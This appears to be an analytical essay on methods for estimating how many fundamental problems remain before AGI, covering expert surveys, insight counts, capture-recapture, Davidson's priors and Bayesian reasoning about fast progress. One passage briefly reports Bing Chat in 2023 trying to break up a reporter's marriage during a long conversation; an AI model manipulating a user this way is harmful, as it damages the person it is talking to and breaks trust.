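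Timothy Meese, the only respondent on vision in Hanson's survey, estimated that the field had covered 5 per cent of the distance and that progress was slowing. Meese studies the early stages of human vision, so he may have been judging how well scientists understand human sight rather than how well machines see. Engineers can build a good image recogniser without knowing how the visual cortex works.

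We could learn little about AGI even from accurate answers about subfields. To get a single date, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but Grace and colleagues say there is no clear connection between the two. Some subfields, such as speech recognition, are defined by what the software does, while others, such as reinforcement learning, are defined by a method. If one method works well enough to automate everything, the others can stay far from human level forever. Pretraining on text is a partial example of such a method. A subfield can also surpass human level long before general AI arrives. According to Faltings, software was already better than people at constraint satisfaction in the 1990s, and general AI was still decades away.

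### Sutton's quarter

In a 2026 podcast interview, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, called language models an amazing and unanticipated breakthrough in the skilful use of language (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). But he said there is much more to intelligence than fluent language: "It's like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence."

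Sequoia summarized Sutton as saying that language models represent a quarter of intelligence, but he was talking about language. The difference matters because language models also write software and carry out plans. Sutton thinks the rest of intelligence includes learning continually, forming new abstractions, and learning a model of the world and planning with it.

If we treat the quarter as a distance and date the start of AI research to 1956, Hanson's formula gives 70/0.25 − 70, or another 210 years. Sutton's own estimates are much shorter. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he gave a one-in-four chance of human-like AI by 2030 and an even chance by 2040. In July 2026 he said that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. For 20 years to be enough, researchers would have to cover the remaining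 three quarters about ten times as fast as they covered the first. Unless he expects that acceleration, he can't mean that a quarter of the work is done.

Sutton's research plan suggests why he might expect the rest to go quickly. The Alberta Plan, which he wrote with two colleagues, has 12 steps. He considers the second, continual learning in deep networks, almost the most important because it "unlocks everything else". He says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". In his proposed solution, the system would learn a separate learning speed for each parameter, so that most parameters would hardly move when a new example arrived. It would also keep adding new units with random settings and test which ones were useful. Sutton hopes to have this working within a couple of years. Javed, his co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, adds that it would probably mean training new models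 from scratch, because existing ones haven't learned to learn this way.

The number of steps completed is a poor measure of the work completed. Completing one of the 12 steps would remove far more than a twelfth of the difficulty if Sutton is right, but that same step could take longer than all the others if he is wrong about the solution.

### A quarter of what?

Intelligence has no agreed unit, as distance has the kilometre, so a fraction of it doesn't by itself show how much work is left. Sutton's quarter could be a share of the abilities on some list, of the brain's activity, of the economic value of human thought, or of the research needed. He didn't say which he meant, and in a conversation he had no particular reason to. These shares could differ, since language might be a tenth of the abilities on a list and still be involved in most office work.

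Some measurements do have units. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is measured in hours. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, and that a model has reached eight hours. In hours, it has covered 5 per cent of the distance. But horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so we could count doublings instead. It takes about 8.9 doublings to get from one minute to eight hours, and about 13.3 to get from one minute to a working month, so by this count the model has covered 67 per cent.

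Doublings are the better unit for forecasting if each takes about as long as the last, which depends on the resources developers put in. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if growth in computing power slows as OpenAI's spending plans imply, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, with longer delays for longer horizons and higher reliability. In that scenario later doublings take longer than earlier ones, so even the fraction of doublings completed would make the remaining wait look shorter than it is. That fraction also depends on treating a one-month horizon as the endpoint, and nobody knows whether that is right.

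Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, has measured the distance in another unit, the computing power that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, so the same scale measures progress in both hardware and ideas. This is probably the neatest solution anyone has proposed, but the amount is highly uncertain and may not exist. If AGI needs ideas that computing power can't replace, no amount would have been enough in 2020. Anyone who uses this unit therefore assumes an answer to whether any fundamental problems remain.

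Checklists avoid this difficulty by counting abilities, but they don't measure how much work each one takes. If each of ten abilities takes twice as much research as the one before, the first takes one unit of effort and the tenth takes 512, out of a total of 1,023. A field that has achieved the first nine scores 90 per cent on the checklist but has done only about half the work. If each ability takes three times as much research as the one before, the field has done only about a third.

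Researchers have some reason to expect the hardest problems to come last, since they naturally start with what looks tractable, and the problems that remain have resisted earlier attempts. But a late problem can be easy if an earlier discovery has already solved most of it, as pretraining did for planning.

The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues show how misleading the average can be. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, so at that rate the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years. But none of the gain was in long-term storage, so *f* is zero for that ability and the formula gives no date.

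## Can the number left be estimated from the rate at which problems were solved?

Hanson's method relies on people's impressions of how far their field has come. A dated record of discoveries looks like firmer evidence. If researchers have been making major discoveries at a steady or falling rate, the record might show how many are left.

### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group listed the major insights in the history of AI and built an interactive forecasting model from the list. The group defines an insight as an advance in understanding that lets machines do more without using more resources. Gains that come only from extra computing power don't count, so the model's forecasts rest on the assumption that scaling alone won't be enough.

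A review of timeline forecasts by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains a model built by the Median Group. The model fits a straight line to the running total, since 1945, of discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 design that lets a neural network carry information across a long sequence. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line to the date when all of them would have been found.

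The list itself contributes surprisingly little to the answer. Suppose it has *k* insights from *T* years, and the user guesses that they are a fraction *f* of the total. The total is then *k*/*f*. At *k*/*T* insights a year, finding the rest takes

$$\text{years left} = \frac{k/f - k}{k/T} = \frac{T}{f} - T$$

The number of insights cancels out, which leaves Hanson's formula, though the cancellation is exact only if the line starts from zero in 1945. If a user enters 50 per cent as the share of insights already found, the remaining half takes as long as the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, so AGI arrives in 2091 whether the list has 20 insights or 200. Entering 90 per cent gives 2026, and entering 10 per cent gives 2675. The model calculates a date from the user's guess about how much is left, so it doesn't estimate how much is left.

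Users who don't want to commit to one fraction can choose a Pareto distribution, which spreads the guess over many possible totals and leaves some probability for very large ones. In its usual form, the chance that AGI needs more than *N* insights is (*k*/*N*)^*a*, where *a* controls how fast that chance shrinks. With a steady rate of discovery, the chance of completing the list within *t* years is then

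$$P(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{a}$$

Epoch AI gives the model's probabilities of AGI as 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. Setting *a* to about 0.22 produces figures close to all of these. Setting it to 1 gives 53 per cent by 2100 and a median of 2091. The list of insights can't be used to determine which value is right. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five forecasting models, they gave this one 3 per cent.

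The estimate also depends on what counts as an insight. If only advances as significant as the transformer count, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that GPT-3 and most later language models use, then someone who said in 2010 that AGI was two insights away, and who now says it is one away, could have been right both times. But one insight in 16 years is almost no evidence about the rate. If insights arrive at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one every three years to one every 630 years.

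Progress may also come without any identifiable insight. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, a programmer recalls large software projects that had no "aha" moment and ended only when nothing was left to do, and wonders whether the route to AGI will be similar. Reasoning training may already be an example. If it was mostly hard work on a known method, it would not appear in a list of insights.

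### What a slowdown can show

A straight line never bends, so it can't show where the list ends. A curve that flattens might. Software engineers have this problem when they want to know how many faults remain in a program, and one of their tools is a discovery curve:

$$N(t) = N_\infty\left(1 - e^{-bt}\right)$$

*N*(*t*) is the number of faults found by time *t*, *N*∞ is the total, and *b* is the rate at which testers find any given fault. Testers find faults more slowly as fewer remain, so the speed of this decline shows roughly how many there were at the start.

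The same arithmetic works for research problems. In an invented example, researchers solve eight problems in one five-year period and six in the next. Six is three quarters of eight, so the curve predicts three quarters as many again in each later period: 4.5, then 3.4, and so on. The whole series adds up to

$$N_\infty = \frac{8}{1 - 0.75} = 32$$

Researchers have solved 14 of the 32 problems, so 18 are left. This seems to give the number remaining without anyone having to guess what fraction has been solved.

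The estimate depends heavily on the date of a single problem. If one problem moves from the earlier period to the later one, each period has seven, so there is no slowdown and the curve gives no finite total. If one moves the other way, the split is nine and five, and the estimate falls from 18 remaining problems to about six.

Real problems seldom have solution dates that precise. Step-by-step prompting got models to think longer about hard questions in 2022, but o1 didn't come out until September 2024. If the boundary between two periods fell in 2023, someone could defend counting this problem in either period.

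A split of eight and six could easily be due to chance. If a coin toss decided which period each of the 14 problems fell into, the split would be at least that uneven 79 per cent of the time. A split of 12 and two would be needed to establish a slowdown at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the estimate from the curve would then be that less than one problem was left. With a list this short, the method can show a slowdown convincingly only when the work seems almost finished.

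Software engineers have much more evidence for this kind of estimate. If testers find 800 faults in one month and 600 in the next with the same amount of testing, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also have a program to test, and they can count the hours they spend testing it. AI researchers have a handful of large problems, and for most of them there is no agreed date when work began or when the problem was solved.

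### What overlapping lists can show

Ecologists have another way to estimate what nobody has found yet. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If it includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

Lists of problems can take the place of catches. Suppose one expert names six problems and another names eight, with three in common. The longer list contains half of the problems on the shorter one. If the experts worked independently, it should contain about half of all the problems, so there are 16. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems with *m* in common:

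$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{6 \times 8}{3} = 16$$

The two experts have named 11 different problems between them, which leaves five that neither has named.

This estimate isn't precise even when the assumptions hold. If there are 16 problems and the experts choose independently, their lists will share exactly three problems only 39 per cent of the time. There is a 24 per cent chance that they will share two, which gives an estimate of 24 problems, and the same chance that they will share four, which gives an estimate of 12.

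Experts don't choose independently, though, because they read the same papers and one another's lists. Suppose that one expert in the example reads the other's list and replaces one of their own items with an item from it. The lists now share four problems, so the estimated total falls from 16 to 12 and the estimated number of unnamed problems falls from five to two, although nobody has solved anything. Shared reading therefore makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also too low because some problems are more conspicuous than others, and everyone will name those even without reading one another's lists.

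Vague labels also make the estimate too low. *35 Thoughts* calls sample efficiency a crude label for what is probably a tangle of abilities. Learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule of a puzzle from two examples and settling into a new job may or may not take the same skill. If two experts both write "sample efficiency" but mean different skills, they appear to have named the same problem when they haven't. If they describe one problem in different words, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high.

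The recent lists by Hassabis, Dupoux and colleagues, Kriuk, and the sceptic who sees no progress on six problems allow a small trial. Together they name ten problems, if similar entries are merged and partial matches count as matches.

| Pair of lists | Length of each | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic, Dupoux and colleagues | 6 and 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Hassabis, the sceptic | 6 and 6 | 4 | 9 |
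| The sceptic, Kriuk | 6 and 7 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Dupoux and colleagues, Kriuk | 6 and 7 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Hassabis, Dupoux and colleagues | 6 and 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Hassabis, Kriuk | 6 and 7 | 3 | 14 |

The top two estimates are too low, since the four lists already contain ten problems. The sceptic's list and the one from Dupoux and colleagues are especially alike. LeCun, one of those colleagues, has argued for years that AI needs world models and hierarchical planning, so the sceptic may have taken some entries from him. The other estimates range from zero to four problems beyond the ten already named. Splitting "memory" into several problems or merging "reasoning" with "planning" would change that range.

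No version of this method can count a problem that nobody would think of listing. Such a problem cannot appear on either list, so it does not affect the overlap. The 16 problems in the invented example therefore include only those that experts of this kind might have named.

### Forty limitations from 25 experts

A better test would need many lists from people in different fields. Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 came close to providing them. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or elsewhere in computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. They named 40 limitations of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). The map of dependencies that Cremer and Whittlestone drew from the interviews included 34.

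There is a version of the overlap method for more than two lists:

$$\text{unnamed problems} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here *f*₁ is the number of problems that exactly one expert named, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two named. If many problems were named by only one expert, asking more experts would probably have turned up more. Suppose 20 of the 40 limitations were each named by one expert and ten were each named by two. The formula would give 20²/(2 × 10), or 20 limitations still unnamed. If only five had been named by one expert, and ten still by two, it would give about one.

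Cremer's published results don't allow either calculation. They pool the limitations in one anonymous list, so readers can't tell how many experts named each. Cremer wanted a wide variety of arguments and wasn't trying to measure how common each was. From the count of 40 alone, we can't tell whether the list is nearly complete or a third short.

Even with the individual answers, an estimate based on their overlap could be too high or too low. Cremer adapted the questions to each expert's field, so a philosopher didn't get questions about adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a network. That reduces the overlap and would make the estimate too high. Most of the experts worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, where people who study advanced AI tend to know one another's arguments. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate too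 low. Cremer also kept each expert's own wording, recognised that some of the 40 problems might be the same one under different names, and concluded that the true number could be larger or much smaller.

The experts didn't agree on a number. The optimists found it plausible that all the fundamental discoveries had already been made, and that more data and computing power would remove several of the supposed limitations. The pessimists expected essential insights to be missing. One of the 40 limitations was a poor ability to form and parse grammatical sentences. GPT-3 appeared a few months after the last interviews, and no one now lists grammar as a limitation. The optimists were right about grammar, but that is little evidence about the other 39 limitations.

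### The chance of AGI each year

We can ask how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year without counting the problems that remain. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson works out how likely the person should think AGI is in the years ahead. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

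He starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to work out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Under this rule, something that has never happened in *n* attempts has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening at the next. AGI had not appeared in the 64 years up to 2020, so the chance for 2021 would be 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 about 20 per cent.

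Davidson rejects these figures, because the same rule would have told researchers in 1956 that they had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. He therefore uses a more general rule:

$$P(\text{success at the next attempt}) = \frac{1}{\gamma + n/\alpha}$$

The chance of success on the first attempt is 1/*γ*. The other setting, *α*, controls how quickly failures reduce that chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, it drops to 1 in 200 if *α* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *α* is 10. Laplace's rule is the case where *γ* is 2 and *α* is 1.

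Davidson's central choice is a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with *α* set to 1. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is one minus the chance of 16 more failures in a row, and in the product almost everything cancels:

$$1 - \frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379} = 1 - \frac{363}{379} \approx 4.2\%$$

(Epoch AI's explanation gives 4 per cent as the first-year chance, which is a slip. It is the chance by 2036.)

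The answer therefore depends mostly on the 1 in 300 figure, and Davidson says the arguments for it are fairly weak. He compared AGI with other groups of projects, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to build. His 11 examples of scientific and technological advances took a median of 75 years. From comparisons like these, he settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent when he measured attempts by growth in research effort instead of calendar years, and 15 per cent when he used growth in computing power. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18.

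Davidson's own tests suggest that one cannot work backwards from such a figure to the number of missing breakthroughs. He built versions of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and adjusted each so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years stayed the same. The chance by 2036 was 4.2 per cent with one achievement, 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with 100. It rises slightly because a project that needs many achievements is very unlikely to finish early, so more of the same 100-year chance falls in the later decades. The person in isolation knows only that at least one achievement is missing, so 99 of the 100 could already be done.

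If the person learned that several achievements were still missing, the chance might fall. Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do, including this kind. Extending his calculation to the end of 2026 adds six more years without AGI, each counted as a failure. The chance of AGI in the following year then falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the chance by 2036 is 2.6 per cent. Those six years included almost everything that happened between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, and says that people who trust the evidence should rely less on his results.

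Davidson's model is still useful against two common arguments. The first is that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long and failed. In the model's central case, 64 years of failure only lowered the annual chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so someone who now gives a very low chance must have expected AGI to be extremely hard from the start. The second is that something that has taken 70 years will probably take about 70 more. The same reasoning gives roughly another 140 years if *α* is 0.5, a value Davidson also considers plausible.

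### When research effort grows

All these calculations become less reliable when effort changes. A software company that doubles its testing staff but finds the same number of faults as the month before has good reason to think that faults are getting scarcer. Davidson's central estimate is that AI research effort grows by 11 per cent a year, which would double it in less than seven years.

The discovery curve can allow for this if *t* measures effort instead of time. Suppose the later of the two periods in the invented example had twice as many researchers as the earlier one. With eight problems solved and then six, the total must satisfy

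$$N_\infty(1 - x) = 8, \qquad N_\infty(1 - x^3) = 14$$

where *x* is the fraction of problems that survive one unit of effort. The power of three appears because the two periods together used one unit of effort plus two. The solution is *x* = 0.5 and *N*∞ = 16, so only two problems are left instead of 18.

| Problems solved in each period | Left, if effort was constant | Left, if effort doubled |
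|---|---|---|
| 9, then 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 8, then 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 7, then 7 | No finite number | 4 |
| 6, then 8 | No finite number | 11 |

Even an accelerating record can now imply that few problems are left. But the last column assumes that twice as many researchers solve problems twice as fast, and they may instead duplicate one another's work or wait for the same scarce computers. The answer would then lie between the two columns, which for the last two rows means anywhere from a handful to infinity. Both columns also assume that every problem is equally likely to be solved next, so they can miss a very hard problem that nobody has made progress on, because it has almost no effect on the curve.

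The Median Group's straight line has the same weakness. Epoch AI points out that it could be too optimistic if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. These two effects may have offset each other since 1945, with a growing number of researchers keeping the line straight as discoveries became harder. In that case, the line will bend when the number of researchers stops growing.

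### When the list grows

Unlike a fisherman counting the species in a lake, people who list what AI lacks can't assume that the total will stay fixed during the count, because a gap can be hard to notice until earlier ones have closed.

*35 Thoughts* gives an example from computer graphics. In the 1980s and 1990s, the films at the annual SIGGRAPH conference always had something that the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. Nobody complained about the hair while the lighting was wrong, but once somebody had worked out how to make hair move properly, a torchlit adventurer who had looked astonishingly real the year before could look ridiculous.

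With GPT-5, too, what had looked like one problem turned out to be at least two. The 2022 sceptic had complained that GPT-3 couldn't choose to spend extra computation on harder prompts. Reasoning training gave models a good use for the extra computation, but deciding when to use it was still a problem. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made that decision itself, and many users said it often got it wrong.

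Reliability is a clearer case. Hardly anyone listed it as a remaining problem in 2020, because agents couldn't do ten minutes of useful work, and that was a bigger problem than occasional mistakes. Small error rates started to matter once agents could attempt long jobs.

Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used an early version of GPT-4, exposed a behavioural problem in much the same way. In a long conversation in 2023, it tried to break up the marriage of Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. As the blogger understands it, Microsoft and OpenAI had tested the chatbot only in short, practical exchanges. A chatbot too weak to sustain a long conversation would never have revealed this problem.

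The blogger also noticed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at GPT-5's launch that AGI would arrive when AIs could learn continuously, a gap the blogger had never heard him name before. This is weaker evidence that the list of problems grows, because Russell had already asked for systems that learn cumulatively. The problem moved up the list as others went away.

If AGI means doing everything that people can do, one can argue that none of these problems was really new, because the requirements have been fixed from the beginning and only our knowledge of them has grown. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI gets further away with every advance, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable, since we still don't know how many problems are undiscovered. The Median Group's user has to guess a fraction of a total that includes them. Experts can't list these problems, so the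 overlap between their lists can't reveal them. A discovery curve fitted to the known problems will flatten as those run out, even if more are about to be discovered.

It's possible to allow for this in principle. Suppose that solving a problem exposes *c* new ones on average. If researchers know of *R* problems now, they will have to solve

$$R + cR + c^2R + \cdots = \frac{R}{1 - c}$$

before the list is empty. With ten known problems, that comes to 20 if every other solution exposes a new one, and to 100 if nine solutions in ten do. If each solution exposes one new problem on average, the sum has no limit. A single idea can also remove several problems at once, as reasoning training did, and that pulls the other way.

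Comparing old lists with new ones won't give a value for *c*, because a problem missing from an old list wasn't necessarily hidden. Russell's list doesn't include sample efficiency as a separate problem, but researchers already knew in 2019 how many games AlphaStar had needed.

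## Does fast progress show that little is left?

Most people who think AGI is close haven't fitted a curve to a list of discoveries. They have seen AI do things they expected to wait decades for, and have concluded that not much can be missing. Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI has improved faster, or at more kinds of task, than people expected.
2. Such progress is likelier if few fundamental problems remain than if many do.
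3. So few fundamental problems probably remain.

The strength of fast progress as evidence depends mostly on how much likelier it is when few problems remain than when many do. If fast progress would be nearly as common with most of the problems still unsolved, it should hardly change anyone's mind about how many are left.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *F* be the hypothesis that few fundamental problems remain, say three at most, and *M* the hypothesis that many do, say ten or more. Ignoring the numbers in between keeps the sums simple. If *E* is the new evidence, then

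$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}$$

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that few or many fundamental problems remain, and then learns that a new model has passed a hard programming exam. Developers can train for such exams, so suppose the chance of a pass was 0.8 if few problems remain and 0.6 if many do. The probability that few remain rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent. Suppose instead that the person learns that one model does well on a dozen unrelated tasks that nobody trained it for, and that the chance of this was 0.6 if few problems remain and 0.1 if many do. The probability that few remain then rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent.

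The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 10 per cent would go to 13 per cent after the exam and to 40 per cent after the broad surprise. But optimists and sceptics could start at the same probability, agree about everything AI has done, and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about how likely this much progress would be if a great deal were still missing.

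Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. If five successes like the programming exam were independent, and each was 4/3 times as likely if few problems remain as if many do, together they would raise the probability that few remain from 50 to 81 per cent. But models got better at mathematics, programming and physics at about the same time, largely because of the same reasoning training, so those gains are closer to one independent success than to three.

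Anyone who responds to a fast year by raising their probability that few problems remain must be willing to lower it after a slow one. With the figures above, a failed programming exam would have lowered that probability from 50 to 33 per cent, and the absence of a broad surprise would have lowered it to 31.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan explained why he had come to expect AGI sooner. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at at least 95 per cent of economically valuable work.

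| Chance of AGI | Irpan's date in 2015 | Irpan's date in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50 per cent | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90 per cent | 2070 | 2070 |

Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected and deep reinforcement learning a little faster, while transfer learning, in which a model reuses on one task what it learned on another, had improved more slowly. He first concluded that he should have been less certain, so he widened the gap between his 10 and 90 per cent dates from 25 years to 35. This is a sensible response that people often skip. Repeated wrong forecasts show that a forecaster's model of the field is poor, which is a reason to take a very early date more seriously and not to rule out a late one.

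Irpan had other reasons for bringing the early dates forward. He had been judging the difficulty of AGI by the research tools of the day, without allowing for better ones. Small improvements multiply, so making each of ten parts of the research process 1.26 times better gives a tenfold gain. He also now expected computing power to account for about 65 per cent of progress, up from 50 per cent.

Another writer's median date for AGI had moved from the 2080s in about 2008 to 2050 after AlphaGo, and then to about 2030 by 2022. That year the writer went further and wondered whether the kind of intelligence people care about might be simpler than long division. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't divide arbitrarily large numbers in a single step, yet it could write stories, dialogue and working code. Progress wasn't limited to language either. Google DeepMind's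 Gato performed 604 different tasks, including controlling robots, with a single set of parameters, and it was about 0.2 per cent of the size of Google's largest language model.

The comparison with division is a little unfair because GPT-3 runs once for every token. It has a thousand passes to write a thousand-token story, but the writer allowed it only one for the division. Even so, it was remarkable that a program trained only to predict text could do so much, and few people had expected it.

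The writer also noticed that many improvements came from hunches and small tweaks, with no theory behind them, and that newcomers could contribute within months. A network of a quite different design seemed to match transformers of similar size. The writer reasoned that if one line of research stalled, several others could replace it. This is a good argument that progress will continue, but a weaker one that little is left, since a field with many easy discoveries could be near its beginning. The writer described AI as just entering the steep part of its growth.

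### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In the most thorough recent check, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes an especially rapid route to AGI, was among the most accurate forecasts, and events moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it had described.

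Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models passed 50 per cent a year before that.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight.

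Other forecasters did well, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasts for most other benchmarks were fairly close, though one was 20 points too low. One participant in the same survey overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. So whether progress was "faster than expected" depends a good deal on whose expectations one uses. The inference that few problems remain depends on how probable the progress was if many remain, and a badly informed forecaster's surprise is a poor guide to that probability.

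Todd's explanation of his forecasting errors is another reason to doubt that they show few problems are left. He hadn't known whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how scores grow. If steady progress doubles a low score at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. A model that starts at 2 per cent is still at only 16 after three doublings, then reaches 64 after two more. The score seems to leap suddenly after years of failure, although progress hasn't sped up. Both mistakes concern the speed of progress on a particular test, and someone could make either of them whether two fundamental problems remained or twenty.

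The mathematical results are harder to dismiss. Before 2026 a sceptic could reasonably have listed original mathematical insight as a fundamental problem, and many expected it to take decades, but it is no longer one. Mathematics, however, suits AI unusually well. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) attributes AI's success in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting to plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, and argues that AI is weaker where results arrive slowly or are hard to interpret. Nearly all the benchmarks on which Todd found large forecasting misses are in fields with those advantages. Forecasters expected AI to have a small effect on GDP and employment, and they were roughly right. If many problems remain and most of them lie outside mathematics and programming, we would expect a run of surprises within those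 two fields.

The 2022 writer proposed a useful check for people who are still sceptical. They can remove from their present belief the effect that recent progress should have had, and ask whether they would ever have held the belief that is left. Someone who now gives "few" a 20 per cent chance, and accepts that recent progress was six times as likely under "few" as under "many", must have started at 4 per cent. If they were never that pessimistic, either they have changed their mind too little or they don't really accept the factor of six. Optimists can run the same check with the same factor, and one who is at 95 per cent today must have started at 76 per cent.

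### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this inference the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Calling something a first step assumes that there is a last step and that it lies in the same direction. Dreyfus compared the AI optimist to someone who climbs a hill and takes this as a sign that they will reach the sky if they keep going.

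Early translation programs improved quickly in the 1950s, and many researchers thought that only a few problems were left. Bar-Hillel replied in a 1960 review that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard. His example was a sentence about a child who finds a toy box in "the pen". To translate it, a program has to choose between a writing pen and a playpen, which requires knowing how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought no existing or imaginable program could make that choice.

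Language models now get such sentences right easily. So Bar-Hillel was correct that the early successes were a bad guide to how soon the rest would follow, but wrong about what machines could ever do. The solution came decades later from networks trained on enormous amounts of text, not from better dictionaries and grammar rules.

Speech technology has a similar history. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026), a veteran of the field, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues were convinced that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. A 2005 collection of Bill Gates's predictions shows that he had given six different years, ranging from 2002 to 2015, by which speech recognition would be mainstream. Pieraccini writes that meeting the expectations took almost thirty more years and a completely different technology. Speech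 recognition did improve during those years, so the people making the promises had real progress to point to.

Dreyfus's argument implies that early success is equally likely whether or not the goal is near, and so is not evidence either way. That is too strong for AI today. Better translation alone is evidence only about translation, but it would be odd for a method that can also write software and prove theorems to have nothing to do with general intelligence. Dreyfus's argument still holds for the last step, because success at many tasks doesn't rule out a remaining one that needs a different method, as conversation did for the speech researchers.

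### When easy problems go first

Even if every step lies in the right direction, the steps can differ enormously in length. Suppose a field starts with 20 fundamental problems. Ten of them take five years each on average and ten take 50. Researchers work on all of them at once, and each problem has the same chance of solution every year until somebody solves it. The number left after *t* years is then, on average,

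$$R(t) = 10e^{-t/5} + 10e^{-t/50}$$

| Years | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

After ten years the field has solved about half of its problems. Ten years later about seven would still be left, although at the earlier rate the field would have finished in about nine. On average, the field solves the last one 146 years after the start.

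A second field that began with only the ten easy problems has solved 6.3 of them on average after five years, while the first field has solved 7.3. Judged by the number of solutions, both fields are making excellent progress, but the first, which is slightly faster, has far more left to do. In this example, early speed is therefore almost no evidence about the total number of problems, and the little evidence it gives is that a faster field has more of them.

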